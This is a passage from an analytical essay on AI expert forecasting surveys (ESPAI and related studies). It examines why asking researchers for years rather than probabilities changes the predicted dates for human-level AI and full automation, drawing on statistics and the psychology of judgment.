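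LEAP's published results allow a comparison of the two approaches on the same answers. For the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles are 9% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues' averaged distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6% between the same percentiles, a range over 40% wider. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 dates for AGI are also medians of this kind. An average of the experts' full distributions would probably be wider, which is another reason not to compare those dates directly with ESPAI's.

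Statisticians have proposed other ways to combine probabilities, including the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% barely lowers it, to 5.05%. The same change lowers the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single 0% or 100% makes the result 0% or 100%, and ESPAI has many such answers. Adamczewski avoided this by capping extreme values, and found that the geometric method roughly matches the ordinary mean when probabilities below 10% are raised to 10% and those above 90% are lowered to 90%. That cap is severe for ESPAI, because the survey asks half of its respondents for the dates by which they think the probability reaches 10% and 90%.

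It isn't obvious which method is best. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. The average tends to be too spread out because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to the uncertainty each had already stated correctly.

### The band around the curve

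The narrow 95% band around each published curve covers only sampling error. Respondents' opinions vary much more widely, as the raw HLMI answers show.

In 2023, the 837 people in the fixed-years group gave a mean chance of 34.7% that HLMI would arrive within 20 years. Numbers between 0 and 100 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most about 48 points. Dividing that by the square root of 837 gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so a 95% band would extend no more than about 3 points above and below the mean. The middle 70% of the answers ran from 4% to 75%.

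Adamczewski drew a band containing 95% of the individual curves and found that it covered almost the entire chart. Adamczewski's own chart shades only the middle half of the curves. With HLMI and FAOL answers pooled, that half still ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

Sampling error does matter when comparing rounds. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, and found that a difference that large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0001) if the two groups of researchers held the same views.

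A small error in probability shifts a date more where the curve is flatter. Between 20% and 50%, the HLMI curve rises by almost two points a year, so an error of one point moves a date by about six months. Between 50% and 80%, the FAOL curve takes an average of 24 years to rise by one point. A band that looks equally thin on both charts can therefore leave the 80% date for FAOL uncertain by many decades, not counting any error from the extrapolation.

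## The gap between asking for years and asking for probabilities

The 2023 aggregate curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 24 years, but it averages over two groups that gave quite different answers. Grace and colleagues also drew a curve for each question format, and the fixed-probabilities curve reaches 50% after 17 years, while the fixed-years curve takes 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

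The table shows the median answers to the HLMI question in the two ESPAI rounds and in the 2019 resurvey of people who had answered in 2016. All these respondents read the same definition of HLMI.

| Survey | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% |
| Resurveyed group, their answers from 2016 | 17, 47, 97 | 2%, 10%, 22% |
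| Resurveyed group, their answers from 2019 | 20, 40, 100 | 1%, 4%, 10% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |

In 2016, AI Impacts found that the median respondent asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance within 40 years. Grace and colleagues report that respondents asked for probabilities again gave later forecasts in 2022, but their paper doesn't give the size of the gap.

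For now, the comparison ends in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Katja Grace said in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, replying to a forum question about newer surveys (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*).

The two formats produce different dates, but in both the date moved closer between 2016 and 2023. The median 50% date went from 40 years away to 20, and the median chance within 40 years rose from 30% to 50%. The later of the two fitted dates for 2023 is 34 years away, which is still closer than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for both formats combined in 2022.

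The resurveyed group's overall 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the tables in *Forecasting AI Progress* show different results for the two question formats. The 27 people who answered in years barely changed their forecasts (p = 0.86). The 22 who answered in probabilities became more doubtful (p = 0.03), and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. If their beliefs had stayed the same, that chance should have risen slightly, because 40 years now ran to 2059 instead of 2056. With so few people in each group, the difference could still be luck, and a low p-value in one group and a high one in the other don't prove that the groups changed differently.

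### The raw answers double too

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting does not create it. In Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 answers, the median 50% date is 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. The fitted dates also differ by a factor of 2. The fixed-years group's mean answers are close to the fitted curve too. The group gave a mean chance of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, and a straight line between those two points crosses 50% after about 35 years, compared with 34 on the fitted curve.

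Comparing medians across the formats is fair, since medians of years and medians of probabilities give the same curve. The same logic works away from the median. The people with the earliest dates are also the people with the highest probabilities, so the 15th percentile of the years should match the 85th percentile of the chances. In a few places, both groups' answers in Adamczewski's tables refer to the same probability, which allows a direct comparison of dates:

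| Respondent and date, 2023 | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, median respondent, 10% date | 5 years | 10 years | 2 |
| HLMI, median respondent, 50% date | 20 years | 40 years | 2 |
| HLMI, late respondent, 10% date | 20 years | 40 years | 2 |
| HLMI, early respondent, 50% date | 7 years | 10 years | 1.4 |
| FAOL, median respondent, 10% date | 40 years | 50 years | 1.25 |
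| FAOL, early respondent, 10% date | 10 years | 10 years | 1 |

Here an early respondent is someone at the 15th percentile of dates, and a late respondent is someone at the 85th.

For HLMI, the gap appears across the whole group, from people who expect it soon to people who doubt it will come for decades, so a handful of extreme answers could not account for the gap. The ratios are rough, however, because respondents like round numbers such as 20 years and 50%. A true ratio of 1.7 could easily show up as 2.

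The gap for FAOL is much smaller at the 10% level, and for early respondents it appears only at higher probabilities. An early respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date 20 years away. The matching respondent in the fixed-years group gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and 60% within 50, so their 50% date was between 20 and 50 years away.

### Whether the gap could be chance

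Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) noted in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that people thought the question format in the 2016 survey had affected the answers, but that no statistical analysis supported this conclusion. That was a reasonable objection to a comparison of medians, and two later surveys help to answer it.

In their main 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues asked 139 people the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format and 150 in the fixed-years format. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, then used a regression to predict the logarithm of the number of years until the 50% date from the question format and 15 other variables, including citation count and the region where the person had studied. Format was the only variable that clearly predicted the dates, with a coefficient of −0.570 and a standard error of 0.195.

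The paper describes this as dates that were 57% shorter in the fixed-probabilities format, but that reads the coefficient as a percentage. The other numbers in the regression make sense only with natural logarithms. For example, one model's intercept of 4.2 means about 67 years with natural logarithms but about 16,000 years with base 10. The reduction is therefore 1 − e^(−0.570), or about 43%. Equivalently, the fixed-years dates were about 1.8 times as far away (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.6). ESPAI's ratio of 2 in 2023 is well inside that interval.

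Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to mention that none of the coefficients remains significant after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when a team tests many variables at once. That standard seems a little too strict for question format. Unlike the other variables, which were respondents' own traits and opinions, the format was assigned in an experiment, and the 2016 survey had already suggested the direction of the difference.

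Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two formats for HLMI in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues used their significance tests to compare survey years, not formats, but their results are enough to check this. Their fixed-probabilities curve passes 50% after 17 years, so the mean chance at 20 years must be above 50%. The fixed-years group's mean for 20 years was 34.7%, more than 15 percentage points lower. Each group had more than 800 people, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.4 points, and the gap is more than six times that.

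### "Chance date bias"

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, a short page based on the 2016 survey, names the effect and defines it as a tendency to forecast events later when the question asks for the chance by a certain year. AI Impacts calls the evidence "modest" and says it had not seen the bias elsewhere.

While preparing the 2016 survey, the team tested its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. These workers also gave later dates in the fixed-years format for most of the questions. AI Impacts doesn't report how many workers took part or how it assigned them to formats, so the pretests can't show how large the effect was. But they make it less likely that the gap comes from something peculiar to machine learning researchers.

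AI Impacts says it doesn't know which format produces more reliable answers. It doesn't claim that the fixed-years answers are the wrong ones, though the word "bias" could suggest this. Comparing the formats can only show that at least one group's answers are off.

### Later, or more spread out

The same page describes the fixed-years curves as a little flatter than the others, which is different from being later. Shifting a curve later delays every date by the same number of years, whereas flattening it can leave the 50% date in place and delay the 90% date.

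The 2016 questions about occupations help to tell these apart. In nine cases, the fixed-probabilities group's median date fell exactly on a year that the other group had to judge:

| Milestone, 2016 | Years ahead | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities group | Median chance from the fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
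| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| One of the last occupations | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years group gave the lower chance in eight cases and the same chance in one.

In the answers about truck drivers, both groups gave a 50% chance at 10 years, but the fixed-years answers were more spread out. The fixed-years group gave a 75% chance at 20 years and 95% at 50 years, while the other group reached 90% at 20 years.

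For retail salespeople, the 50% date was 13.5 years away and the 90% date was 20 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. In the fixed-years format, they were about 17 and almost 50 years away, if the chance rises in a straight line between the years the survey asked about. The median 10% and 90% dates in the fixed-probabilities format were only 15 years apart. In the fixed-years format, the median chance was already 30% at 10 years and did not reach 90% until nearly 40 years later, so the range was more than twice as wide.

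For the job of AI researcher, the whole curve seems to be later in the fixed-years format. The fixed-probabilities group put the 10% date 25 years away, while the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance only at 50 years. HLMI in 2023 looks similar, since the median 10% and 50% dates were both twice as far away in the fixed-years group. The gap between those two HLMI dates therefore also doubled, from 15 years to 30, but in both groups the 50% date was four times as far away as the 10% date.

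For jobs and HLMI, fixed-years answers usually imply later dates, spread over more years, than fixed-probabilities answers. The 2023 median ranges of 45 years for HLMI and 60 years for FAOL came only from the fixed-probabilities question, and the fixed-years question would probably have produced wider ones. It's hard to say how much wider for HLMI, because the median fixed-years respondent gave it only a 50% chance by the last year on the form.

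The gap for retail salespeople was still there in 2023. According to Adamczewski, at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave machines an even chance or better of being able to do the job by 2043. In the fixed-years group, the median chance for 2043 was 50%, and a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less. The gap was just as wide at the 90% level. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance for 2073, but more than 85% of the other group gave an earlier year for that probability. Retail work is much more familiar than HLMI, so a vague or exotic definition can't be the only reason for the gap.

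### Narrow tasks, where the gap sometimes reverses

The surveys also asked about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the pattern for these is much less tidy. Zhang and colleagues tabulated the task answers by question format for both 2016 and 2019, so the answers can be checked for matches like those in the table of occupations.

In 2016, for 13 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median date of exactly 10 years for one of the three probabilities, so the two groups' chances of success within 10 years can be compared. The fixed-years group gave a lower chance for eight of these tasks, the same chance for three and a higher chance for two. Most of the differences are in the usual direction, but if lower and higher were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

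In 2019 the lean was the other way. Of 12 tasks that allow the comparison, the fixed-years group gave a lower chance for three, the same chance for one and a higher chance for eight. Laundry shows the reversal most clearly:

- **2016:** the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% date 10 years away, while the fixed-years group gave a 55% chance within 10 years.
- **2019:** the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date 10 years away, while the fixed-years group gave an 80% chance within 10 years.

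Only 10 to 29 people answered about each task in each format, so the result for any one task means little. The overall pattern is more informative, especially after sorting the matches by the probability that the fixed-probabilities group had in front of them. This table uses every exact match in the two surveys, including those at other years, so some tasks appear more than once:

| Probability in the fixed-probabilities question | 2016: fixed-years chance lower, equal, higher | 2019: fixed-years chance lower, equal, higher |
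|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 7 |
| 50% | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 0, 6 |
| 90% | 8, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |

In 2019, the fixed-years group gave a higher chance in seven of the eight cases where the other group's figure was 10%, but in only two of the six where it was 90%. This pattern fits a flatter probability curve, which starts higher and ends lower. In 2016, the fixed-years group also gave a lower chance in eight of the nine cases at 90%, but there was no sign that it gave higher chances at 10%.

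Flatness could therefore be the more general effect, with lateness depending on the question. The evidence is thin, though, because the same respondents answered about several tasks, so the matches are not independent.

The task results show that asking for probabilities doesn't always produce later dates. The finding still holds for HLMI, where the fixed-years group gave later forecasts in every survey that compared the formats. This includes the 2019 survey, where fixed-years questions often got earlier dates for tasks.

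The choice of years may explain the reversal. The fixed-years question about tasks offered 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019, so 10 years went from the nearest choice to the most distant. For HLMI, the main 2019 sample was still asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and the gap kept its usual direction. The 2019 team also changed the wording of the task questions, asking when a lab would achieve a task and make it public instead of when the task would become feasible. That is a less likely reason for the reversal, because people in both formats read the new wording.

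## Why the two question formats could give different dates

Several habits of judgment could help explain why fixed-years answers are later for HLMI, only more spread out for truck drivers, and earlier for many narrow tasks in 2019. Psychologists have studied some of these habits by asking people about quantities with known answers, such as temperatures and populations. Those experiments suggest what to look for in the AI surveys, but only the survey answers can show whether an explanation fits AI dates.

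### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give a range for an unknown quantity, they usually make it too narrow. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) note in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that when people give ranges they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside. People are much more realistic when they judge the probability of a statement they are given, such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants."

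Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) compared these two kinds of question. In their probability questions, people judged how likely a quantity was to fall on one side of a single value, much like in ESPAI's fixed-years question, but in their range questions people gave both ends of a range. To remove that difference, Hansson and colleagues had two groups of 20 students work with the same ranges. Each student in the first group gave 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Each student in the second group took the ranges from one student in the first and judged the probability that each contained the true figure.

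The students who judged ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and those who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the other group. The difference therefore came from the task, not from who was in each group.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found in two experiments that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged the probability of ranges instead of producing the ranges themselves. They also turned the finding into a method, which Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) describe in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. A person judges the probability of a range, and the experimenter widens or narrows it until the judged probability reaches the target. The resulting ranges were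 less overconfident, but the same people went back to narrow ranges when next asked for them directly.

### A few examples from memory

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference with the naive sampling model. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population remembers a few similar countries, perhaps four in Asia, and treats them as representative. To judge whether the population is between 25 and 60 million, the person counts how many of the four are in that range. If one is, the person answers 25%. To give a 50% range, the person instead uses the lower and upper quartiles of the same four populations.

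A proportion in a small sample is right on average, but a range from a small sample is too narrow. This is easiest to see for a 100% range, which runs from the smallest remembered value to the largest. If the target is like the n remembered cases, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order of size. It falls outside the range only if it comes first or last, so the range contains it with probability

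(n − 1) / (n + 1)

That is 50% for three examples and 67% for five. In the team's simulation with 188 real countries, 100% ranges from three examples also contained about half of the true values, while 50% ranges from four examples contained only 34%. Part of the shortfall arises because small samples tend to be less spread out than the population, and the rest because their centers often differ from the population's.

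More knowledge doesn't necessarily make people's ranges better calibrated. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (2004), Hansson, Juslin and Winman trained 26 people on the invented incomes of 136 companies, giving half the people twice as much practice as the rest. The better-trained group made more accurate point estimates, but its ranges were no better calibrated. A sample size of five examples fitted both groups best, which suggests that working memory limits how many examples people use. A later thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, also found that short-term memory limits the sample. If this carries over to AI researchers, their expertise won't necessarily make their ranges wide enough.

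It is harder to apply the model to HLMI than to Burma, because there are no earlier arrivals of HLMI to remember. Researchers would have to draw on other technologies or imagined futures. Suppose that Eva, another invented respondent, thinks of five futures in which HLMI arrives after 6, 12, 18, 30 and 60 years. With the interpolation rule from the simulation, she would answer as follows:

| Probability in the question | Years Eva would give | Chance she would give if asked about that many years |
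|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 | 20% (one future in five) |
| 50% | 18 | 60% (three in five) |
| 90% | 48 | 80% (four in five) |

The right-hand column is the same for any five different dates, because the 10% date always falls between the first two and the 90% date between the last two. The model therefore predicts that fixed-years answers will be higher than expected at the early end and lower at the late end, with only a small difference in the middle.

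The truck driver answers fit this well at the late end, where the fixed-years group gave 75% for the year that the fixed-probabilities group gave as its 90% date. The 2019 task answers fit at both ends. The HLMI answers don't fit. In 2023, at least half of the fixed-probabilities group put their 10% date no more than 5 years away and their 50% date no more than 20 years away. If everyone answered as Eva does, the median fixed-years respondent would have given at least 20% for 10 years and at least 60% for 20 years. The actual medians were 10% and 30%. Narrow ranges may explain why fixed-years answers are more spread out for some milestones, but they can't explain why the fixed-years group's HLMI dates are later.

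ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question also differs from most of the laboratory tasks because it asks for each date separately instead of for a range. Haran and colleagues report that Soll and Klayman (2004) reduced overconfidence modestly by asking for the two ends of a range separately. ESPAI's ranges might therefore show less overconfidence than ordinary laboratory ranges do.

### The years on the form

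The years in the fixed-years question could act as anchors, values that pull answers towards them even when they carry no information. In one experiment, participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a random number, then estimated the percentage. Their estimates were biased towards the random number. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on a computer model of judgment, explains that people search for an answer in small steps from the suggested value, so a short search stays close to it. The model also covers an opposite effect, in which suggested values close to the truth push estimates away.

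Fixed-years respondents give probabilities and never estimate a date, so anchoring could matter only if the years on the form changed which dates came to mind before they settled on a probability. They should then expect an event sooner if they would otherwise have placed it after those years, and later if they would otherwise have placed it very soon.

| Event | Median 50% date in the fixed-probabilities format | Years on the fixed-years form | Expected effect of anchoring | Fixed-years dates were |
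|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry, 2016 | at most 10 years | 10, 20, 50 | later | later |
| Retail salesperson, 2016 | 13.5 years | 10, 20, 50 | later | later |
| Folding laundry, 2019 | 10 years | 1, 5, 10 | earlier | earlier |
| HLMI, 2016 | 40 years | 10, 20, 40 | earlier | later |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 50 years | 10, 20, 50 | earlier | later |
| FAOL, 2016 | 90 years | 10, 20, 50 | earlier | later |

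Anchoring fits the results for the nearer events, including the reversal for laundry, but it predicts the wrong direction for all three distant ones. It could still affect those answers if some stronger cause outweighs it.

Respondents might also anchor on their own first answer. In the fixed-probabilities format, they start with the 10% date, a small number of years, and might not move far enough from it for the other two. In the fixed-years format, they start with a small probability and might not raise it enough for later years. Both errors would make the fixed-years dates later than the fixed-probabilities dates. But if anchoring explained the gap, the first answers should not show it, and for HLMI in 2023 the median 10% date was already twice as far away in the fixed-years format.

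### Even odds and equal shares

People who are unsure of a probability may lean towards treating the possible answers as equally likely, which Fox and Clemen (2005) called a bias toward the "ignorance prior". Their estimates then depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect the paper called partition dependence.

For a question with two outcomes, such as whether HLMI will exist in 20 years, the drift would be towards 50%, raising low probabilities, lowering high ones and leaving answers of 50% unchanged. Some of the high probabilities fit this pattern, such as the one for retail salespeople at 20 years, which dropped from 90% to 60% in the 2016 survey.

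A drift towards 50% doesn't explain the low probabilities. For surgeons at 10 years, the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 10% chance, and the fixed-years group gave 5%. For FAOL at 50 years, the figures were 10% and 3%. In both cases the fixed-years answer is further from 50%. In 2023, the median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the group showed no pull towards 50%. The drift also can't explain why the chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job within 50 years was 50% in one format and 10% in the other.

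Respondents could instead treat the years on the form as dividing the future into four categories. For HLMI these are the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. If respondents gave each category an equal chance, the cumulative chances would be 25%, 50% and 75%. The 2023 medians were 10%, 30% and 50% for HLMI, and 0%, 2% and 10% for FAOL, all well below those figures.

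The means in Adamczewski's tables give one hint that respondents split the probability equally between periods. On average, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI an 18% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, 16% in the next 10 and 20% in the following 20, so the last period got almost the same share despite being twice as long. This does not show that respondents divided the probability evenly, because a person can sensibly think that HLMI is more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the 2050s. For FAOL, the averages were 6%, 6% and 12%, and the third period was three times as long as each of the first two.

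### Too little allowance for longer periods

A respondent might treat 40 years as not much longer than 20. The chance they give of AGI within 40 years would then be too low compared with the chance they give for 20, and the gap between the two formats' results would grow with the length of the period.

The HLMI answers show some sign of this. If the yearly chance stays constant between the fixed-probabilities group's median dates of 5, 20 and 50 years, their curve gives about a 26% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 83% within 40. The fixed-years group's medians for the same periods were 10%, 30% and 50%, so the gap grows from 16 to 20 to 33 percentage points.

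The yearly chance of AGI implied by the fixed-probabilities medians keeps rising, but the fixed-years medians imply about 1% a year in the first 10 years, 2.5% in the next 10 and only 1.7% in the 20 after that. This kind of drop would appear if people didn't allow enough for the last period being longer.

But the gap already appears at 10 years. Doubling the number of years the fixed-probabilities curve takes to reach each probability gives about 10%, 26% and 50% at 10, 20 and 40 years, close to the fixed-years medians. Respondents answered as if every period were half its real length, rather than as if they had trouble with only the longest one. The 2016 answers about truck drivers do fit the second pattern, with no gap at 10 years and a gap at 20.

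The reversal for laundry also fits this explanation. People might give similar sets of numbers whatever the periods are, which is another way of allowing too little for their length. The chance they give for 10 years would then be higher when 10 years is the longest period on the form, as in 2019, than when it is the shortest, as in 2016. But anchoring would produce the same result, and the new wording in 2019 could also have contributed.

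### Having to name a year

Someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing has no 90% date, but the fixed-probabilities question still asks for one. If this person names a distant year instead of typing "never", the curve reaches 90% when it should level off at 80%. The fixed-years question avoids this problem because it asks for probabilities, which this person can keep at or below 80%.

Few people typed "never". The mean answers for FAOL in 2023 were about 508,000 years for a 10% chance, 784,000 for 50% and 1.01 million for 90%. "Never" was counted as 100 million years, and roughly half of the 774 FAOL respondents answered in this format, so two, three and four "never" answers, respectively, would produce these means. Apparently only about 1% of the group said that FAOL would never reach a 90% chance, although the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave it only a 10% chance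 within 50 years. Some doubters could have named very late years instead, since at least 15% gave 500 years or more for the 90% date.

This problem should mainly affect the 90% dates of events that people doubt will ever happen. It can't explain why the 10% date for HLMI is twice as far away in the fixed-years format, because someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever happening still has a 10% date. It also doesn't explain the wide gap between the two formats' 90% dates for retail salespeople, since most respondents in both formats seem confident that machines will be able to do that job. Even for HLMI, a "never" box might not move the median 90% date, since many of the people who would tick it may already give dates later than the median.

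The fixed-probabilities question may also make dates earlier at every probability, as they were for HLMI. Because every blank asks when HLMI will exist, respondents may picture ways it could arrive, whereas being asked "how likely is it" may also bring to mind reasons it might not. Part of the naive sampling model could then still hold, with the two groups drawing on different imagined futures. But this is speculation, and it doesn't explain why the gap reversed for many tasks in 2019.

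### The formats compared on other quantities

Laboratory comparisons can also suggest which format to trust, but they disagree. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas and colleagues, 2008) had people describe their uncertainty in both ways using a probability wheel, which shows a chance as part of a circle. In one method, participants found the value of a quantity that matched a fixed chance on the wheel. In the other, they found the chance that matched a fixed value.

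The fixed-value method, the counterpart of asking about fixed years, did slightly but consistently better. Its results were more accurate and precise, and the cumulative probabilities more reliably rose from one value to the next. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that this contradicts earlier findings by Murphy and Winkler. They think it is unclear which method better represents what an expert believes. They recommend fixed values where possible because people find them easier. For a quantity with no upper limit, they advise either asking the expert to set a limit first or asking for values at fixed probabilities. The date of HLMI has no upper limit, so their advice doesn't clearly favor ESPAI's fixed-years question.

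Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two formats by asking 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble. In one format, participants gave values for five fixed probabilities, and in the other they divided 100% among five fixed ranges. Accuracy in the first survey correlated more strongly with accuracy in the last one when participants gave values (0.58) than when they gave probabilities (0.26).

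This favors fixed probabilities for finding good forecasters, but a consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate, for example by always giving dates that are too early. The team also scored the two formats by different rules, and Zhu and colleagues used simulations to trace part of the difference in consistency to quirks in the scores for the probability format. Participants made more mistakes when they had to give values. Some gave values that fell as the probability rose, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve.

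Haran and colleagues tested a version of the fixed-values format in which bins cover every possible outcome. Participants assigned the bins probabilities that added up to 100%. The team then computed a 90% range from these probabilities and compared it with the 90% range that people gave directly.

| Participants | Quantity | Direct ranges containing the true value | Ranges from bins containing the true value |
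|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents | Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 74% | 88% |
| 116 online workers | Temperature in Washington, DC, a month later | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in a laboratory | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, participants also gave the two ends of a 90% range as separate answers, as in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question. Those ranges also contained the true temperature 74% of the time, so separating the ends did not improve the hit rate.

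The experiment on presidents is the closest to a question about AI dates, since the answers were years. Ranges from the bins were 36 years wide on average, compared with 18 years for direct ranges. People who used the bins first also gave wider direct ranges, about 21 years instead of 16. Using the bins seems to have made them consider more possibilities, not just report the same ones differently. However, participants knew that all of the answers were between 1900 and 1999.

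The midpoints of the bin-based ranges were not significantly closer to or further from the truth than the midpoints of the direct ranges in any of the three experiments. The benefit of bins came from covering more possibilities. If this carried over to HLMI, bins would probably widen the fixed-probabilities ranges, but we would have no particular reason to expect more accurate 50% dates.

The choice of bins would also affect the answers. In the temperature experiment with online workers, the team varied the size and number of the bins. People who saw smaller bins spread their probability over more of them, but not enough to make up for the smaller size, so their ranges were narrower. An AI survey with 5-year bins might produce narrower ranges than one with 20-year bins.

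### What different years would show

None of these causes explains HLMI's later dates by itself. Narrow ranges probably contribute to the difference in spread, and having to name a year may bring some 90% dates forward. Anchoring and too little allowance for longer periods are also possible causes, especially for jobs and tasks. A general drift towards even odds looks unlikely, because the lowest probabilities move away from them.

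A survey team could narrow down the explanations by randomly varying the years it asks about. One third of the fixed-years group could be asked about 5, 10 and 20 years, another third about 10, 20 and 40, and the rest about 20, 40 and 80. Everyone in the group would give the chance of AGI within 20 years, but 20 years would be the longest period on one form and the shortest on another.

| Possible cause | Chance for 20 years when it is the shortest period, compared with when it is the longest |
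|---|---|
| Anchoring on the years offered | lower |
| Equal shares across categories | lower |
| Too little allowance for the length of each period | lower |
| Drift towards even odds | the same |
| Ranges that are too narrow | the same |
| Having to name a year | the same |

If the answers for 20 years differed, the fixed-years format would be causing at least part of the problem. If they didn't, the list of years would be an unlikely cause, and the fixed-probabilities format would be a more likely one.

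Two smaller changes would help separate the causes that predict a lower chance. Adding 12 and 15 years to the usual form would create more categories before 20 years without changing the shortest or longest period, so people who divide their probability equally among the categories would give a higher chance for 20 years. Mentioning a distant year only in the instructions would test anchoring without changing the periods that people judge. For the fixed-probabilities format, the team could give a random half of respondents a "never" box and see whether their 90% dates were later.

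A survey as large as the one in 2023 could detect fairly modest effects. The 837 people who answered the HLMI question in the fixed-years format could be split into three groups of 279. The difference between two groups' mean chances would have a margin of error of at most about 8 percentage points. For comparison, the median chance for laundry within 10 years was 25 points higher when 10 years was the longest period than when it was the shortest.

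## Other changes of wording that move the dates

In the 2023 ESPAI, asking for probabilities instead of years moved the date for HLMI 17 years later. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a difference of 69 years. The aggregate curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI, when machines can do every task, and in 2116 for FAOL, when they can do every occupation.

### Every task and every occupation

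Under their literal definitions, FAOL can't come after HLMI. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, or is itself one long task, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the surgeon's job. FAOL could come first, because HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living. The wording in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also makes FAOL's condition easier to meet, because HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish every task", while FAOL requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

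Researchers have nevertheless dated FAOL much later in all three published rounds, as the 50% dates from Grace and colleagues show:

| ESPAI round | HLMI | FAOL | Difference in years | Time to FAOL divided by time to HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |

The difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates shrank by 35 years between 2022 and 2023, but only because both dates moved closer to the present. The ratio of the years until FAOL to the years until HLMI grew slightly. The FAOL date is also much less stable. It moved 28 years later between the first two rounds and then 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved 1 year earlier and then another 13.

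The difference between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it, even though the FAOL curve passes 50% well beyond the last year on the fixed-years form. In Adamczewski's tables for 2023, the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, the same as the median chance of HLMI within 10 years.

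The gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers is also unlikely to be luck. AI Impacts assigns people to the two questions at random, so the groups should hold similar views. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance, a difference more than nine times its standard error.

ESPAI contains a third, indirect estimate. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their area had happened since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the HLMI date, because each answer concerns one area of AI, and machines have to reach human level in the slowest area before they can do everything.

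### Is it the assumption about science?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference, but they point to two features of the questionnaire. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Researchers who expect a catastrophe to halt AI research should therefore give later dates for FAOL, even if they regard the two milestones as the same event.

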